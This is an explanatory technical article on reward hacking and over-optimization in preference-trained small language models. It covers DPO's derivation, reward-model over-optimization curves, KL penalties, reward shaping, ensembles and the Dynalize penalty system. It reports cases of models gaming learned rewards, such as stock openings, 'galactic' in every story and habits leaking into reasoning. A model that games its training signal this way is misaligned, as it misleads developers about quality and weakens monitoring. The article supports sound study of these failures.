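# Reward hacking and task degradation under preference optimization in small language models

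## What preference optimization trains a model to do

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons. People, or AI models acting as judges, pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Training then makes answers like the chosen one more likely relative to answers like the rejected one. Developers usually apply it after a model has learned language from a very large body of text and has seen examples of how to respond to requests. It suits goals that are easier to recognise than to demonstrate. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert answers.

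The preference comparisons only approximate what the developer wants. A model can score higher on them without giving better answers, or while losing skills that no comparison tested.

Developers of small models face this problem too, and no standard boundary says which models are small. Sood and Savelka (2026), in *Punching Above Their Weight*, found earlier papers that used ranges of 100 million to 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), 1 to 9 billion, and anything up to about 30 billion. The position paper *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) sets the limit at about 10 billion. What these definitions share is that a small model runs on a phone, a laptop or a consumer graphics card. At 16-bit precision the weights take about 2 GB per billion parameters, so a 3-billion-parameter model fills 6 to 7 GB of the 8 GB in many current phones, and an 8-billion-parameter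 model needs about 16 GB. From here on, "small language model" means one with roughly 0.1 to 8 billion parameters.

Cost explains much of the interest in small language models. According to the same position paper, serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as serving one with 70 to 175 billion parameters, and fine-tuning the smaller model takes a few hours of GPU time. Running a model on the user's own device also keeps data local, and a developer can cheaply train it to stick to the one output format that other software has to parse. Preference optimization is an ordinary step in making such models. Hugging Face finished its 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 with a variant called Anchored Preference Optimization, and the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a preference stage for an 8-billion-parameter model.

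### The probability of an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of these:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

Here π stands for the model, often called the policy in the literature. The products of token probabilities are tiny, so researchers work with their logarithms, which are sums of the tokens' log-probabilities. Twenty tokens with a probability of about 0.135 each give a log-probability of −40, which corresponds to a probability of about 4 in a billion billion. Even a good answer can have a probability this low, because there are vast numbers of ways to word a reply. In practice, only differences in log-probability matter, and a drop of 1 makes an answer about 2.7 times less likely.

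Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers token by token. Training minimizes a loss, which is −log π(y|x) summed over the examples. SFT can train the model toward a good answer, but it cannot mark one answer as worse than another.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). One widely used set, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, holds about 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses and a human choice between them. Other pairs are made without a rater. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026), which covers models of 70 to 410 million parameters, creates rejected answers by cutting good text off mid-clause, shuffling its sentences, or giving it a continuation from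 another passage.

To turn choices into something a model can learn from, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score r, the reward, and that the chance of a rater choosing answer 1 over answer 2 is

p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2.3 gives 91%. Adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing, a fact that DPO later exploits.

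### The first route: a reward model and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first estimates the hidden score. Developers typically take a copy of the SFT model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train it on preference pairs with the loss −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)). The resulting reward model can score any answer, including ones no rater saw.

The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model towards higher scores. The objective is

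maximise E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is an average over prompts and over the model's own answers, and π_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. KL divergence is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over answers drawn from the model in training. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The number β sets the price of drifting. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

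This approach needs a second network and repeated generation of answers. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, these require resources beyond those used for SFT, but still few compared with the original training on text.

### The second route: DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) drops both the separate reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the same objective in four steps.

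1. Take the objective above for an arbitrary reward r: maximise E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

2. Solve it exactly. For each prompt the objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*), with

   π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

   so the best choice is π = π*, where the second KL term vanishes. In short, π* ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β): every answer keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add to one. It runs over all possible answers, which makes it far too expensive to compute.

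3. Rearrange to express the reward through the model: r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

4. Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers and cancels. Replace π* with the model in training, π_θ, and fit it to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood. The loss for one pair is

   L_DPO = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

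The quantity r̂(x,y) = β log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] is the implicit reward, so the language model doubles as its own reward model. The implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one is the preference margin, and the DPO loss is simply −log σ(margin). Its gradient, which gives the direction of each update, is

∇L_DPO = −β · σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)) · [∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)].

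Training moves against this gradient, so the bracketed term raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The σ term is a weight that is near 1 when the implicit reward ranks the rejected answer well above the preferred one, and near 0 when it ranks the rejected answer well below. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

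The loss does not require the preferred answer to end up more likely than the rejected one. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works out when the preferred answer stays less likely. By the formula in step 2, the optimum shifts the log-probability gap between the two answers by the reward difference divided by β. With a reward difference of 1 and β = 0.1, the shift is 10. If the preferred answer's log-probability starts 15 below the rejected answer's in the reference model, it is still 5 below at the optimum. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF then pursue different goals, but this seems too strong because their own formula gives the RLHF optimum the same wrong ranking. The safer conclusion is that both methods reward improvement over the reference model, and that a poor reference model can leave the ranking wrong.

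DPO was first tested on small models, of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as judge, its summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. DPO also needs little equipment. Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, ran it on a 350-million-parameter model in Google Colab, a rented notebook service. SFT raised the share of helpful answers from 22% to 56%, and adding DPO raised it to 66%. The gain from DPO was five more helpful answers on 50 test prompts, as rated by an automatic reward model. On a model the size of GPT-2, *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found only marginal gains from DPO over strong SFT, and even a slight loss elsewhere could cancel gains this small.

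### A worked example

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −42. After some DPO training with β = 0.1, these values fall to −45 and −70.

| Answer | Reference | After training | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −40 | −45 | −5 | −0.5 |
| Rejected | −42 | −70 | −28 | −2.8 |

The margin is −0.5 − (−2.8) = 2.3. It started at 0 because the two models were identical, so the loss has fallen from −log σ(0) = 0.693 to −log σ(2.3), about 0.096. This looks like a clear success on a training chart. The pair's weight in the gradient has also dropped from 0.5 to 0.09, so further training on it will change the model little.

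The loss fell even though the preferred answer became e⁵, or about 148, times less likely, because the rejected answer's probability fell by a much larger factor. This drop in the preferred answer's probability is called likelihood displacement. Both answers lost probability to other answers, which could be better than the preferred answer or could be gibberish, since the loss for this pair contains no term for them.

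### The two roles of β

In the formula for the optimum, a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. When the preferred answer's reward is 1 higher than the rejected answer's, the ratio of their probabilities is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times its value under the reference model if β is 0.1, and e² (about 7) times if β is 0.5.

But β also multiplies the gradient. At the first update the margin is zero, so the weight is exactly one half and the gradient with respect to the log-probability gap has magnitude β/2. Under plain gradient descent, doubling β doubles the first step, just as doubling the learning rate would. A short run may stop long before reaching the optimum, in which case the size of the steps can matter more than where the optimum is.

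Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at different values of β and measured the initial gradients and final drift from the reference model. The initial gradients were proportional to β to within about 2% over a twentyfold range. The final drift rose and then fell as β increased. The model barely moved from the reference at β = 0.0005, while the KL divergence was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01.

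A simple model reproduces the hump. Let Δ be the margin before multiplication by β (23 in the worked example), and suppose updates on a pair effectively cease once the push falls below some tolerance τ. Training then stops at

Δ = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1).

If β is below 2τ, the push is too weak from the start and the model stays where it is. Drift peaks at a β of about 4.6τ and then shrinks as β increases. Since τ combines the effects of noise, a decaying learning rate and the length of the run, shorter training should move the peak to a larger β. AdamW, an optimizer that rescales its steps according to recent gradients, hides part of the effect, though Kruzhilov still found it at very small β. Drift can't be determined from the loss, because the loss depends only on the product βΔ. Two of the runs, at β = 0.01 and 0.02, had almost identical losses, but their KL divergences differed by a factor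 of about three.

The literature describes β in opposite terms. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports a method that uses small β for assertive updates and large β to guard against overfitting. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, calls larger β "higher alignment pressure", and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that large β moves the model aggressively and risks forgetting. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP^2DPO*, also link larger β to stronger updates, but separate its scaling of the gradient from its effect on how soon a pair stops contributing. Larger β is more cautious at the optimum, but it can push the model harder during a brief run such as Pollanen's, which lasted 200 updates of four pairs each. Knowing that a model was trained with "high β" is therefore not enough to determine how far it moved, which requires the measured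 KL divergence.

### What the signal can fail to capture

Preference optimization trains a model to increase a reward model's score or a preference margin. Either measure can be a poor proxy for the raters' judgement, the quality of the answer, or performance on tasks outside the training data. These failures have different causes and require different checks.

A reward model learns raters' preferences from a limited set of comparisons. As the language model changes, it produces answers unlike any in that set. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) lists high scores for such unfamiliar but inferior answers among the standard explanations of failure. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its preference pairs still cover only a few of the answers the model could give. Raters also disagree about which answer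 is better. In the human study from the original DPO work, people comparing DPO and PPO summaries agreed with one another 65% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They agreed 87% of the time when one summary came from a clearly weaker setting.

Even a perfect copy of the raters' judgement would include their errors about quality. The same study shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Humans preferred the DPO summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. GPT-4 preferred them in only 47% when asked which summary better covered the important points, and it tended to favour longer, more repetitive text. When the question also mentioned concision, the figure for the same summaries rose to 54%. Training a model on GPT-4's answers to the first question would therefore have tended to reward longer summaries.

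Performance on tasks absent from the preference data can suffer even if the labels are flawless, because every update changes weights that other skills also use. Researchers call such losses the alignment tax. Pollanen trained LLaMA-2-7B at 13 values of β and found that higher final preference margins went with lower scores on logic questions (correlation −0.91). The logic score came from only three questions, so the result is a warning sign rather than a measurement of reasoning in general.

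Reward hacking is the broader term for when a model improves on the preference signal but does no better, or does worse, on the intended task. The term doesn't imply that the model intends this; the optimizer reinforces whatever raises the signal. Over-optimization is the stage of training when the signal still rises but true quality falls. Researchers first charted it with learned reward models.

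## Over-optimizing a learned reward model

A reward model scores some answers too high and others too low, and these errors matter more once an algorithm selects for high scores. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so the algorithm favours overrated answers as well as good ones.

### How training finds the errors

Reinforcement learning against a reward model repeats a short cycle:

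1. The policy (the language model in training) samples several answers to a prompt.
2. The reward model scores them. The top scorers include good answers and overrated ones.
3. The update raises the probability of answers that scored above average, along with any feature the overrated ones share, such as a stock opening phrase.
4. The next batch contains that feature more often, and the next update strengthens it again.

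After many cycles, the policy writes answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the score has less to do with quality.

Best-of-n sampling isolates the effect of selection because the model's weights don't change. The language model writes n answers, and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tried this with the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 and checked the chosen answers against known solutions. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers per question. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. In one example, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was a long step-by-step solution that halved the wrong number. On another question, the reward model ranked a short correct answer 976th.

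### The founding experiment

Tracking this decline requires measuring true quality at many points in training, which is expensive with human raters. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and held back a tenth for testing. They trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell.

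Two formulas fit the gold score. Let d = √KL, where KL is the divergence of the optimized policy from the starting one:

- Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The constant a sets the early gain and b sets how quickly it erodes, and each formula has its own values for both. Gao and colleagues write these constants as α and β, but this β is unrelated to the one in DPO. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. They warn that the reinforcement-learning formula probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

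Larger proxies did better. Under reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fit every proxy size, while *b* fell smoothly as the proxy grew. With fewer than about 2,000 preference comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Anyone training a small model on a few hundred hand-labelled pairs is well below that threshold. Using four times as much data improved the proxies, but going over the same data four times did not.

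Policy size mattered much less. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but both reached their best gold score at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results. The smaller policy was therefore no more prone to over-optimization in this setting. However, two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both are far larger than the 100-million-parameter models at the low end of the small-model range.

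Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers outside the proxy's training data, where a feature that used to accompany quality no longer does. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting for a higher proxy score then still raises true quality, on average by half as much as the proxy score.

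### A worked curve

Take the reinforcement-learning formula with invented values a = 1 and b = 0.4.

| d | KL | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.68 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

The slope of the curve is a − b − b·log d. It is zero when log d = a/b − 1 = 1.5, so the peak is at d ≈ 4.5. The gain falls back to zero when log d = a/b = 2.5, at d ≈ 12.2. With this formula, the KL at which the gain returns to zero is always e² (about 7.4) times the KL at the peak.

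Stopping early gives up little of the gain because the curve is fairly flat near its peak. At a KL of 9, less than half the KL at the peak, the policy has 94% of the maximum gain. The curve is very sensitive to b. Lowering b to 0.3, as a larger reward model might, moves the peak to a KL of about 106 and raises it to 3.1. A developer who sees only the proxy score cannot tell which of these curves the model is on.

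*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall with small, openly available models. The policy and the proxy each had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion.

### When a KL penalty fails

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty in the training objective worked like early stopping. It made the policy settle at a smaller KL but did not improve the gold score at any given KL. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

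*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the KL penalty can fail completely if reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme overestimates are rare but not exponentially rare. A policy can then give ordinary answers nearly all the time and, very occasionally, an answer that the reward model vastly overrates.

Suppose the policy raises the share of answers scoring above some threshold t to 1/t. This adds roughly 1 to 1.5 to the average score, whatever the threshold. The KL divergence from the starting model depends on how common such answers already were in that model. The table compares two invented cases: a heavy tail, where a share 1/t³ of the starting model's answers score above t, and a light tail, where the share is e^−t.

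| Threshold t | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed for the gain shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises, so even a large KL penalty hardly restrains the policy. True quality stays the same because almost every answer is unchanged and the rare exceptions score highly because of error. With the light tail, the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 1, however extreme the answers are.

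The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two real reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although the 7-billion-parameter model gave ambiguous results on random tokens. A direct search for high-scoring token sequences found none worth exploiting, because using the best one 1% of the time would produce a KL of about 13 and add only about 0.02 to the average reward.

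Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the KL penalty should raise true quality without limit, yet Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, so the features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse. For small reward models, this seems a better explanation for ordinary over-optimization than rare, enormous errors. A KL penalty still helps in that case, but only by stopping the policy before it has moved too far.

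### Reward shaping

A bounded reward cannot have a heavy tail. Reward shaping applies this idea by passing the reward model's score through a fixed function before training uses it. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several versions on Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model. Their own method, Preference As Reward (PAR), uses

r_shaped = σ(r − r_ref),

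where r_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a rater would prefer the new answer to the reference. Going from a lead of 0 to a lead of 2 raises the shaped reward by 0.38. Going from 5 to 7 raises it by only 0.006, so the policy gains almost nothing by chasing extreme scores.

After one pass through the training data, the model trained with ordinary PPO beat the SFT model only 0.1% of the time on AlpacaEval 2.0, as judged by a language model and adjusted for answer length. The win rate was 70.8% with PAR and 67.0% with simple rescaling of scores to between 0 and 1. Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running average failed completely, perhaps because those limits move up as the scores rise.

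Ordinary PPO's best checkpoint, however, reached 70.5%, slightly above PAR's best of 69.4%. Every method in the comparison peaked between about 69% and 72%. Shaping therefore delayed deterioration but didn't produce a better model. That delay is useful to a developer who can't evaluate the model often, but one who can would do about as well by saving checkpoints and choosing the best.

Fu and colleagues attribute part of the damage to PPO's critic, a second network that learns to predict future reward and becomes unstable when rewards grow large. They saw no reward hacking with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic and compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt.

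### Reward-model ensembles

Shaping limits the payoff from high scores without asking which of them are wrong. An ensemble tries to identify the wrong ones by training several reward models and looking for disagreement. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the scores:

- the mean;
- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimization;
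- the mean minus λ times the variance, or uncertainty-weighted optimization.

Suppose five reward models score answer A at 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, and all five score answer B at 1.5. A has the higher mean, 2 compared with 1.5. However, A's minimum is −2 and its variance is 4, so with λ = 0.5 its uncertainty-weighted score is 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0. Both cautious rules choose B, which scores 1.5 under each because the reward models agree on it.

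Coste and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the preference labels to simulate disagreement among raters. In best-of-n sampling with these noisy labels, five-model ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over single reward models. Over-optimization still occurred when the ensemble's scores were averaged, but not when they were combined using the cautious rules. Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimization but needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score.

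The three rules are closely related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from one expression,

r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where the average runs over the ensemble's scores. A very large β gives the mean and a very small one gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the result is the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so the theory supplies a value for λ. In practice, five reward models give only a rough estimate of the variance, with a typical error of about 71%.

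Errors that all the members share are a more serious limitation. If all five overrate answers that open with praise by the same amount, the variance penalty is zero. Coste and colleagues trained every member on the same data from the same pretrained model, varying only the random seed, which makes shared errors likely. Hahami and colleagues also cite evidence that using the minimum score can work worse than using the mean when an ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

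*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* found that one reward model with three output layers performed about as well as three separate models, so an ensemble can take less compute than it seems. Instead of an ensemble, Yu and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers, and treat a large prediction error as a sign that the text is unfamiliar. When choosing among 512 answers, subtracting this error from the reward raised GSM8K accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%. On BIG-Bench Hard, however, choosing the most familiar answer without using the reward model scored 22.1%, compared with 11.0% for combining the two signals. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) attaches calibrated error ranges to the rewards and uses them to reweight GRPO updates, which reduced reward hacking in experiments on three preference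 datasets.

Fu and colleagues come closest to comparing shaping with ensembles. They tested a related method that averages the weights of five reward models into one. It reached 60.7% on AlpacaEval after one pass through the data, below PAR's 70.8%, and deteriorated during a second pass while PAR remained stable. But averaging the weights discards the disagreement between models that the cautious rules rely on, so the result does not count against those rules. For a developer with one reward model, shaping is the easier first step because it requires no additional reward models, and it can be combined with an ensemble.

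### Penalties written during training

Shaping and ensembles both leave the reward model's particular biases in place. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, October 2026) introduces Dynalize, a system that tries to identify these biases as they emerge. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's answers, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour, and writes a rule describing each one. A second language model checks every new answer against the current rules, and each violation lowers the reward by 0.5.

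The policy, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. This puts it well above the small-model range, although the reward model for creative writing had only 8 billion. The researchers trained the policy for 200 steps on each of two tasks, with and without the written penalties.

Without penalties, a few habits came to dominate the output. In counselling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. Replies also contained strings of questions, menus of options for the client and unrequested lectures on psychology. More than 90% of replies showed at least one of the habits that Dynalize had identified. In creative writing, almost every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

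The habits also spread into the policy's reasoning, the text it writes before its answer, even though the reward model never scored that reasoning. On creative-writing prompts, the share of reasoning that named r/WritingPrompts, the internet forum the prompts came from, grew from 1% to 59%. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding one can change the other. This could make reasoning less useful for monitoring a model.

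| Task and benchmark | Training | Peak | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, MindEval (1–6) | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, MindEval (1–6) | With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing, EQ-Bench (0–100) | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing, EQ-Bench (0–100) | With Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The written penalties slowed the decline but did not stop it entirely. They also raised the peak, which shaping did not do in the Gemma2-2B experiments. Language models judged both benchmarks, and the main judge was the same model that wrote the penalties. Two other judges gave the same ordering in counselling. Counselling scores improved on all five criteria, with the largest gain on one that lowers scores for formulaic and repetitive replies, which is close to what the penalties target.

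Correcting the reward model was less effective. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs targeting the known habits to the counselling reward model's original set of roughly 30,000, then trained a new policy. Its benchmark score again rose and then fell, but its habits were mostly different. The reward model's accuracy on test pairs had hardly changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. Fu and colleagues saw no hacking under GRPO in their experiments, but that result does not hold in general, because Baldo and colleagues trained this policy with a variant of GRPO.

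Dynalize can respond to a habit only after it appears, and it needs a capable model to write the rules and another to check every answer. For someone training a 1-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card, running those models could cost more than the training.

### Cautious DPO before online training

Some developers first train with DPO on a fixed dataset and then continue with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a policy that stays close to its reference during DPO is more likely to exploit the reward model later, contrary to the usual view. They trained Qwen3-14B, again larger than the small models considered here, with DPO at three values of β. They then trained each version on GSM8K problems against an ensemble of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models.

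The paper's measure of hacking damage adds up the periods when the reward-model score exceeded accuracy, with each taken relative to its starting value. It came to 31.1 at β = 0.31, 43.0 at β = 1.0 and 145.8 at β = 2.38. The paper reports a perfect rank correlation between β and damage, with p < 0.05. But three conditions have only six possible orders, so chance alone would produce this one a sixth of the time.

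The measure is also doubtful. The gap was negative for most of training, which by the paper's definition means accuracy was ahead of the reward-model score, and the damage total ignores those periods. The gap reached about −3 million in the low-β run, probably because the calculation divides by a starting accuracy of zero.

The three runs also differed after the DPO stage, because the penalty on drift during the later online training scaled with β too. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effects of the two stages. The proposed mechanism is that a higher β makes the policy's answers less varied, but the measured entropy (a gauge of that variety) was nearly identical in all three runs, at 0.81 to 0.82. The mathematical argument in the paper's appendix even implies that entropy rises with β.

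The study gives a reason to test the usual view, because a high β does not guarantee safety in later training. But the study does not establish that a high β makes hacking worse. A convincing test would hold the online penalty fixed, repeat each condition with several random seeds, and report how far each DPO model had moved from its reference. Quality can also rise and then fall under DPO alone, which has no separate reward model to exploit.

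## Over-optimization when there is no reward model

DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, and the model generates none of its own during training. The usual explanation of over-optimization, that the model finds answers a reward model overrates, therefore does not directly apply. But quality still rises and then falls. Rafailov and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of this effect in 2024, covering DPO and two other methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model.

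*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes the problem with DPO as overfitting, in which a model fits its training pairs at the expense of new prompts, and distinguishes it from over-optimization of a reward model. But overfitting usually appears when a model trains on the same examples repeatedly. In the 2024 experiments, the decline often began during the first pass through the data, so memorisation is unlikely to fully explain it.

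### Win rates at three model sizes

Rafailov and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open research models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model first went through SFT on Reddit posts and their summaries, then made one pass through about 92,000 preference pairs. With three loss functions and seven values of β, this gave 63 combinations of size, loss and β. Each loss depends only on the preference margin m:

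| Method | Loss | Slope at m = 0 | Slope at m = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | −0.5 | −0.09 |
| SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) | max(0, 1 − m) | −1 | 0 |
| IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) | (m − 1)² | −2 | +2.6 |

A negative slope means that training widens the margin. At a margin of 2.3, as in the earlier worked example, DPO still widens it slightly, SLiC no longer changes it, and IPO reduces it towards 1.

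GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset. For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model increased.

The same rise and fall appeared within single runs. When β was small enough to allow a lot of drift, most runs did best within the first quarter of the data, then got worse while the KL divergence kept growing. A quarter of the data is about 23,000 pairs, or 180 updates at the batch size used. The learning rate took 150 updates to reach its full value, so the best model came soon after that. The exact peak is uncertain because the researchers evaluated only a few checkpoints per run.

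At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further than the larger models, won fewer comparisons and began to decline almost immediately, whichever loss it used. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was more resistant to over-optimization, and with IPO it declined little or not at all. Three models from one family are too few to establish that size was the cause.

With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a dip in any one run means little. The evidence for over-optimization is that the same pattern recurs across runs. Rafailov and colleagues also found it with DPO and SLiC on Gemma2-2B, using Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline, and neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy predicted the win rate.

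The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, d(a − b·log d) with d = √KL, also fits these win rates. Its typical error is half that of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in d fits about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate as KL grows, but do not favour this particular formula.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) reports a similar pattern in Llama-3.2-3B. At β = 0.01, most of the methods compared produced their best summaries after 30–40% of the training data and worse ones after that. The same "gold" reward model labelled the training pairs and judged the summaries, so a disagreement between labeller and judge can't explain the decline.

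### Many policies fit the same preferences

The DPO loss contains terms only for answers that appear in the data, which are a tiny fraction of the possible answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁴¹ possible sequences of 30 tokens. A set of 92,000 pairs contains at most 184,000 answers.

Rafailov and colleagues express the problem with a matrix Q, in which each row stands for a preference pair and each column for a possible prompt–answer combination. A row has +1 in the column of the preferred answer, −1 in the column of the rejected answer and 0 everywhere else. If v lists log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] for every combination, the loss depends on the model only through β·Qv. Q has far more columns than rows, so many changes to v leave Qv, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

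Their simplest example has one prompt and three possible answers. One rater preferred y₁ to y₂, another preferred y₂ to y₁, and nobody rated y₃. Suppose the reference model gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability. The total loss is −log σ(m) − log σ(−m), where m is the margin of y₁ over y₂. It is lowest at m = 0, which holds whenever the trained model also gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability. The table shows the loss for several policies with β = 1.

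| Probabilities of y₁, y₂, y₃ | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0 | 1.386 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0 | 1.386 |
| 0, 0, 1 (as a limit) | 0 | 1.386 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.693 | 1.504 |

A model that splits its answers evenly between y₁ and y₂ has the same loss as one that always gives y₃, which could be gibberish. The last policy in the table almost never gives y₃, yet its loss is higher because it gives one of y₁ and y₂ more often than the other.

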